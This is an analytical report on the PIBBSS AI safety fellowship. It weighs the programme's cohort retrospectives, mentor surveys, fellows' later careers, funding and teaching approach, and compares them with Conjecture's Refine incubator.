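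Clarke's project is still a good example of transfer, because Clarke and Bloom turned a biologist's way of thinking into a measurable claim and then found the claim's limits. They also had the advantage of starting with most of the technical knowledge they needed, since Clarke already built computational models and Bloom had written a software library for sparse autoencoders.

Other researchers have since experimented on groups of latents that are active together, though Lamsiyah and colleagues, who surveyed 138 studies, rate co-activation without proper controls as weak evidence about how a model works. Sparse autoencoders themselves have a mixed record. In one test of making a model answer in a chosen language, a method based on them scored 42.3, while a simpler method that used the activations directly scored 84.5. The two methods acted on different layers of the model, so the autoencoder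 may not explain the whole gap. Still, a fellow can successfully bring an idea from another field into alignment research and find that the method it depends on works less well than hoped.

### Importing a method instead of a question

The 2023 fellow who found that methods from computational neuroscience don't carry over one-to-one still thought that some regularities might appear in both brains and artificial networks. Population geometry seemed like one promising approach. It treats the activity of many neurons at once as a point in space and studies the shapes that these points form.

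The fellow didn't explain in the published comments why other methods failed to transfer. One likely obstacle is that neuroscientists usually record a small, noisy sample of a brain's neurons, and many of their methods exist to cope with that. An interpretability researcher can read every activation exactly and rerun the network as often as they like, so they don't face some of the neuroscientist's hardest problems or need the methods that address them.

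Clarke brought a question from biology and answered it mostly with tools that interpretability researchers had already built. The neuroscience fellow tried to bring methods from neuroscience. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, but questions from another field are probably easier to bring into alignment research than methods are. A fellow who wants to import a method could try it in the first two weeks on a small network whose workings researchers already understand. If the method can't recover the known answer there, it is unlikely to reveal much about a large language model.

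### Support added after the first summer

The organisers' biggest disappointment in 2022 was that fellows made progress but shared too little of it. From 2023, each fellow wrote a report at the start, middle and end of the programme. Each report covered the research goal, the plan, how the result might reduce risks from AI, progress so far and a pre-mortem, in which the fellow imagines the project has failed and works out why.

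Ammann and Nesic believed the reports improved the amount and quality of the output. Their list of that year's projects marks only one of the 18 fellows as having submitted no written work. The middle report is probably the most useful to an organiser. If it repeats the original plan and contains no results, not even negative ones, the project has stalled, and there are still several weeks to rescue it.

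The residency made fellows less isolated. One fellow wrote most of a paper of more than 70 pages during the six weeks in Prague, and a mentor who visited for a week wished the visit had been longer. In 2024, fellows also spent three months in London near many other AI safety researchers. But sharing an office doesn't guarantee a close group, and PIBBSS listed better cohort cohesion among its areas for improvement that year. Fellows who know their mentor's research but not each other's projects miss much of the benefit of the residency. PIBBSS had also cut the closing retreat to save money, and later realised that a clear ending mattered more than it had expected.

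A public symposium, added in 2023, gave fellows a deadline and an audience. About 170 people attended the first one. A talk takes less time to prepare than a paper, so other researchers can respond to the work sooner. Clarke presented the co-occurrence results in October 2024 and posted the full account on 20 December.

That delay occurred because surgery had interrupted Clarke's three months and the team wanted to repeat the analysis on larger models. They asked for at least $6,400, mostly to pay two researchers for another month. After that summer, PIBBSS acknowledged that fellows needed more structured support once the programme ended. Asking at the midpoint what work will remain unfinished and who will pay for it would reveal this need before the stipends stop.

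Running all this takes a lot of staff time. In 2023, two organisers shared one and a half full-time jobs, with some outside help. PIBBSS hired a dedicated programme director, Clem von Stengel, for 2024. Von Stengel also organised regular events that drew on researchers around London, which some fellows valued highly. A programme director may not be able to fix a fellow's code, so experimental projects need someone who can. Organisers would notice a lack of technical help when fellows' reports describe weeks of setting up software and very little data.

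### Academic careers and slow publication

The organisers suspected that academic incentives encouraged slower, paper-like work. A fellow with a thesis to finish or a job to secure may also give the project fewer hours, or choose a topic that suits a journal over one that would help alignment. PIBBSS planned to be more careful about accepting people in this position and to encourage all fellows to release intermediate work.

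Some results from 2022 remained unpublished for reasons other than career incentives. Some teams were still developing their projects, and others worried that publication could spread dangerous information. A few projects were mainly meant to inform the mentor's own research and might never lead to a public paper. The organisers sensibly left these decisions to fellows and mentors, but this makes harmful delays hard to identify. An organiser could ask whether anyone besides the mentor has read a draft. If nobody has by the middle of the summer, and the only reason is that a journal might want the paper later, career incentives are probably causing a harmful delay.

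Sometimes the two sets of incentives align. Gabriel Weil's work on liability for AI developers became a law paper, which suited both him, as a law professor, and the fellowship. By 2024, PIBBSS counted more publication-ready research as an improvement. It hadn't necessarily changed its priorities, since fellows could now also share their ideas early through reports and a symposium.

### Fellows without a mentor

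Experienced alignment researchers are scarce, so after the first summer PIBBSS suggested that organisers, other fellows and junior AI researchers could provide some of the feedback instead. In 2023, a handful of fellows worked without a mentor. The organisers allowed this only when they were excited about the research direction and had good evidence that the person could work independently. They thought the arrangement went well.

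That is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of how an ordinary fellow would manage, because PIBBSS had picked these people for their independence. They also lost the programme's main protection against shallow analogies. A fellow without that protection could keep producing work that looks good to people in their own field while nobody checks its claims about AI. An organiser can look through the project reports for a claim about AI that the fellow has dropped or corrected after criticism. If there isn't one by the midpoint, it would be worth finding an alignment researcher to spend an hour on the draft.

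## What the fellowships reported and how much it shows

PIBBSS published a retrospective on each of its first three cohorts, written by the organisers from their own judgement and surveys of fellows and mentors. It does not seem to have published one for the 2025 or summer 2026 cohorts.

| Cohort | Result | Who judged it |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | At least 6–10 of 20 fellows made interesting research progress | Organisers |
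| 2022 | At least 11–15 of 20 gained significant exposure to AI risk and alignment | Organisers |
| 2022 | The fellowship made a significant difference to 12 of 20 | Organisers |
| 2022 | 8 of 10 mentors found it an equal or better use of their time | Mentors |
| 2023 | Better research and more lasting commitment than in 2022 (no counts) | Organisers |
| 2024 | 6 of 8 mentors rated outcomes at 7 out of 10 or above | Mentors |
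| 2024 | 8 of 9 mentors were at least somewhat likely to mentor again | Mentors |

### The organisers' verdict on 2022

PIBBSS believed most of the first summer's value came from researchers understanding AI risk and possible research directions better. The organisers thought they had done better than expected at introducing alignment to people who knew little about it, but they were less happy with their teaching of machine learning. They became slightly more confident that natural and social scientists could learn alignment.

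This is the most direct evidence about the primer, but it is limited. PIBBSS didn't publish what it had expected, or any test of what fellows knew before and after. Someone who has discussed instrumental convergence with a biologist for six weeks can probably tell whether the biologist understands it, but is less able to tell whether the biologist would have learned as much from a good book.

Significant exposure is a low bar, because anyone who attends a reading group and two retreats and then works on an alignment project for three months should gain it. Sixteen fellows arrived with little or no experience of technical discussions about AI risk, so it is a little surprising that fewer than 16 gained significant exposure. If the 11 to 15 who did all came from this group, they made up 69% to 94% of it.

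The count of 12 matters more because it is an estimate of counterfactual impact, the difference the programme made compared with what the person would otherwise have done. PIBBSS based it partly on the fact that many fellows had known little about AI risk. That is good evidence that they weren't about to start alignment research that summer, but weaker evidence about later years, since all had applied to an alignment fellowship and some might have found another way into the field. PIBBSS mentioned fellows who had changed research direction or taken new jobs but didn't say how many, and it acknowledged that it was largely too early to judge long-term commitment.

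Some smaller results are easier to check. One 2022 fellow was organising a workshop on AI risk for a 2023 conference on artificial life, the study of lifelike behaviour in artificial systems. The workshop took place, and Ammann and Nesic listed it among the following year's highlights.

### How much the missing mentors matter

In 2022, ten of the 14 mentors answered the survey, and eight of those ten gave a favourable answer. The other four may have been less satisfied, or just busy, so it is worth working out how much their answers could have changed the result:

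- If all four would have answered unfavourably, the favourable share was 8/14, or 57%.
- If all four would have answered favourably, it was 12/14, or 86%.

One mentor, Peter Eckersley, died near the end of the fellowship and may not have had the chance to answer. Excluding him, the range is 8/13 to 11/13, or 62% to 85%. Either way, most mentors considered the fellowship at least as good a use of their time as the alternative.

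The evidence is weaker for the stronger claim, that the fellowship was a strictly better use of mentors' time. Six of the 10 mentors who answered (60%) said it was, but four didn't answer, so the share among all 14 could be anywhere from 43% to 71%.

These ranges account only for missing answers. The mentors had volunteered for the programme, so they probably liked the idea to begin with. The question was also about the mentor's time, not how much the fellow had learned. Mentors said they valued new perspectives, possible collaborators and progress on research, and a neuroscientist could provide all of these without understanding alignment very well.

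### The 2023 and 2024 surveys

Ammann and Nesic published comments from the 2023 survey instead of totals. One fellow said they had seriously collaborated on research with five people they would not otherwise have worked with, and felt able to take research questions to about 30 new contacts. Another said experimenting with language models had made their learning concrete and shown them what full-time alignment research was like. These two comments were more about the project and the community than the primer. A third fellow valued the chance to ask questions and form their own views on AI risk, which is closer to the primer's purpose.

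The organisers were surprised by how strongly fellows remained committed to working on AI risk. Some went on to teach university courses on AI safety, join safety organisations or become PIBBSS affiliates, who receive longer-term support for their research. It isn't clear how many of the 18 fellows did any of these things.

The most striking praise came from mentors, two of whom PIBBSS named in a later funding appeal. Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, gave Martín Soto a 20% chance of surpassing everyone else in the field. Jan Hendrik Kirchner called Nischal Mainali's findings important for interpretability. Kirchner was not an outsider, since he had entered alignment through PIBBSS.

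One mentor reported learning a fellow's theorem that a weak form of reflective stability is equivalent to dynamic consistency. A reflectively stable agent has no reason to change how it makes decisions, and a dynamically consistent agent sticks to the plans it made earlier. This comment is more useful than Demski's forecast because other researchers can check a proof but would have to wait years to check the forecast.

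For 2024, PIBBSS again published totals but not the number of mentors, so it's impossible to calculate a range like the one for 2022. Its figure of eight out of nine also combines "pretty likely" and "somewhat likely", and a mentor who is only somewhat likely to return may have had a mediocre summer. PIBBSS shared the full report only with funders. One mentor gave modest and therefore more believable praise, describing a fellow's work on interpretability as "a 70th percentile paper" in its area.

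Since PIBBSS reported different measures each year, the surveys can't show whether the fellowship improved.

### The dispute over unpublished research

The 2022 retrospective named three pieces of research that especially excited the organisers. They dealt with how brains shape their own rewards, how to describe goal-directed behaviour using the mathematics of changing systems, and how well humans could resist manipulation by future AI. In the comments, one reader asked why there were no links to the research, and another guessed that there was nothing to link to yet.

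The organisers replied that they had written the retrospective mainly for people running similar programmes and that much of the research was still unpublished. They also thought projects were hard to evaluate from partial results, and offered to discuss a more detailed report with evaluators if they could agree on what information to share.

This explains most of the omission, but one of the two teams working on goal-directed behaviour had already posted two updates online. The organisers linked to them in their reply and could have done so in the retrospective. Without more links, readers had to take the count of 6–10 successful fellows largely on trust.

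At least one other project from that summer led to a paper. Sandbrink and colleagues presented work on intrinsic motivation, the drive to explore or learn without an outside reward, at a cognitive science conference in 2024. This work probably came from the project on how brains shape their rewards. If so, the organisers were right that the research was continuing, though the paper took about two years to come out.

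PIBBSS has been more open since then. Its next two retrospectives listed the fellows' projects, many with links. One project, by Ninell Oldenburg, became a 2024 conference paper with Tan Zhi-Xuan. They simulated agents that assume everyone else follows a shared set of rules and work out those rules by watching when others do and don't comply. An alignment researcher can read the paper and decide whether it is useful, which is much better than relying on the organisers' excitement.

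### Where the fellows went

By early 2026, the Principles of Intelligence home page, *Connecting scientists*, listed 73 alumni "placed in government, AI safety labs, and universities". PIBBSS raised this to "over 73" in its call for the Cape Town cohort and added independent research to the destinations.

The figure of 73 is probably a count of everyone who had taken part. The first three cohorts had 50 fellows, which leaves 23 for the 2025 cohort and any affiliates it includes. A typical cohort has about 20 fellows, so the count can't have excluded many people who left the field. Many fellows also had university jobs when they applied, and a biologist who returned to the same laboratory would still count as working at a university.

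Individual careers are more informative.

**Gabriel Weil** had worked on climate policy and was already an assistant professor at Touro University's law school when he joined the 2023 cohort. His fellowship paper proposed strict liability, which would make AI developers pay for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. It also proposed that when a smaller accident revealed a risk of human extinction, courts should charge the developer punitive damages for that risk, because nobody could sue after an extinction. According to Touro Law's *Faculty Spotlight Gabriel Weil*, he went on to teach a course on law and AI and received an Open Philanthropy grant for his research on liability. He is now an associate professor, as well as a senior fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, and regularly consults with legislators, according to the institute's *Prof Gabriel Weil*.

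Weil credits the fellowship with his start in AI safety. He sits on PIBBSS's board, which gives him an interest in its reputation, but his move into the field is publicly documented.

**Jan Kirchner** moved from neuroscience to alignment and is now a researcher at Anthropic. Kirchner said PIBBSS provided an introduction to the alignment community and a foundation for later research. Of the four careers described here, this is the clearest move out of another discipline.

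**Yevgeny Liokumovich**, an assistant professor of mathematics at the University of Toronto, joined in 2024 to work on singular learning theory. The theory compares statistical models by their free energy, where lower is better. With *n* observations, free energy is roughly *nL* + λ log *n*, where *L* is the lowest average error the model can achieve and λ measures its effective complexity. Liokumovich derived some of the smaller terms that this approximation leaves out. PIBBSS reported that Liokumovich planned to continue collaborating in the area and might supervise PhD students in AI safety. Supervising students could bring in several more researchers, but these plans are weaker evidence than a job or a paper would be.

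**Agustín Martinez Suñé** came to the 2024 fellowship from a PhD in computer science and combined automated planning with language models to give AI agents measurable safety guarantees. PIBBSS described a postdoctoral offer as a direct result of the fellowship, and Martinez Suñé is now a postdoc at Oxford. Computer science is closer to AI alignment than law is, so this career is weaker evidence that outsiders can move into the field.

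PIBBSS chose to feature all four on its website or in its fundraising, and it would be unlikely to feature a fellow who, say, went back to ecology and gave up on AI. Their cases are good evidence that someone can go from another field to serious work on AI safety through the fellowship, but not that this is typical.

The funding appeal also included successes from outside the fellowship, such as neuroscientist Adam Shai's founding of the research organisation Simplex. Shai was an affiliate, so his success is weak evidence of how well the fellowship teaches newcomers.

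### What the grants reveal

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, recommended $239,000 for the fellowship in March 2023, according to Longterm Wiki's *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2023)*. It recommended three further grants totalling $1,686,290 in May 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2025)*.

A funder that had seen two more summers and thought the programme was failing would be very unlikely to do this. But the grant descriptions include only the purpose of the money, so it isn't clear from them what persuaded the funder or whether it had checked the organisers' results.

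This uncertainty matters to funders because they might reasonably support the programme at one cost per person affected and not at another. PIBBSS estimated in its appeal that an extra fellow cost about $30,000, so 20 fellows would cost $600,000. If the fellowship changed what 12 of them did, as PIBBSS believed of its first cohort, the cost would be $50,000 per person affected. If it changed what six of them did, the cost would be $100,000. Both figures are rough and leave out some fixed costs.

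### Separating the primer from everything else

Even if every reported result is accurate, it is hard to know how much the primer contributed. The fellows' seniority, the residency and the support they received all changed in both 2023 and 2024, and any of these changes alone could have improved the research.

The 2024 results raise a further doubt, because PIBBSS judged that cohort's research more complete than before even though the cohort may not have had a reading group. If it had none, more experienced fellows with better support may have managed without one.

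PIBBSS could find out more without a large experiment. It could ask fellows, before and after the reading group, to explain in writing where a given comparison with AI fails. An alignment researcher could then mark the answers without knowing which were written before the group and which after. This would measure what fellows learned, but not whether it improved their projects.

To estimate the effect of the whole fellowship, PIBBSS could follow up with applicants who reached the interviews but narrowly missed a place. The successful applicants were presumably stronger, so simply comparing the two groups would overstate the fellowship's effect. The follow-up would still show roughly how many of the unsuccessful applicants got into alignment without the fellowship.

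### A harsher standard at Refine

In 2022, the AI company Conjecture ran Refine, an incubator for conceptual alignment researchers, who work on what the alignment problem is and how people might solve it. Its organiser, Adam Shimi, wanted the five participants to develop radically different research agendas of their own, and concluded that none of them had.

All five nonetheless told Shimi that they had gained a lot from the programme, and Shimi thought they had all learned a deep model of the alignment problem. Refine might have scored close to five out of five on a measure like PIBBSS's "significant exposure".

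Shimi's standard was probably too high for a short programme, since very few people ever start a new research agenda. But it was a definite target, and readers could see that Refine had missed it. PIBBSS decided before its first summer what kinds of value it hoped to create, but published no numerical targets, so readers can't tell whether 6–10 fellows with interesting progress was a success by its own standards.

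Shimi partly blamed recruitment for the failure. Refine had advertised on websites and forums for effective altruists and rationalists, two communities where concern about AI risk is common, and had attracted rather similar people. Shimi thought PIBBSS had assembled a more diverse group, although it too had trouble reaching social scientists. Conjecture's *What I learned running Refine* lists reasons for not planning another cohort, including the extra effort needed to aim properly at the target and the success MATS was already having with conceptual research. Shimi also thought that researching how to tackle alignment, which was the job of Shimi's team at Conjecture, was a better use of time than training newcomers.

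The other problem was teaching. Refine had spent most of its time on two of Shimi's preferred topics and on feedback. In hindsight, Shimi would have started with a broad tour of existing research, explicit exercises and early work on finding flaws in models of alignment. Participants eventually understood the problem, but if they had understood it from the start, mentors would have needed much less effort to make their ideas relevant. This supports teaching newcomers before they begin a project, though Refine never ran a second cohort to test it.

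An important difference between Shimi's plan and PIBBSS's curriculum is that the plan would introduce existing research early, while "Key Phenomena" mostly leaves out proposed solutions. The two programmes had different needs. Refine's participants were meant to work independently as soon as it ended, so they had to know what others had already tried. Most PIBBSS fellows can learn this from a mentor. For the few without one, introducing existing research early is probably better.
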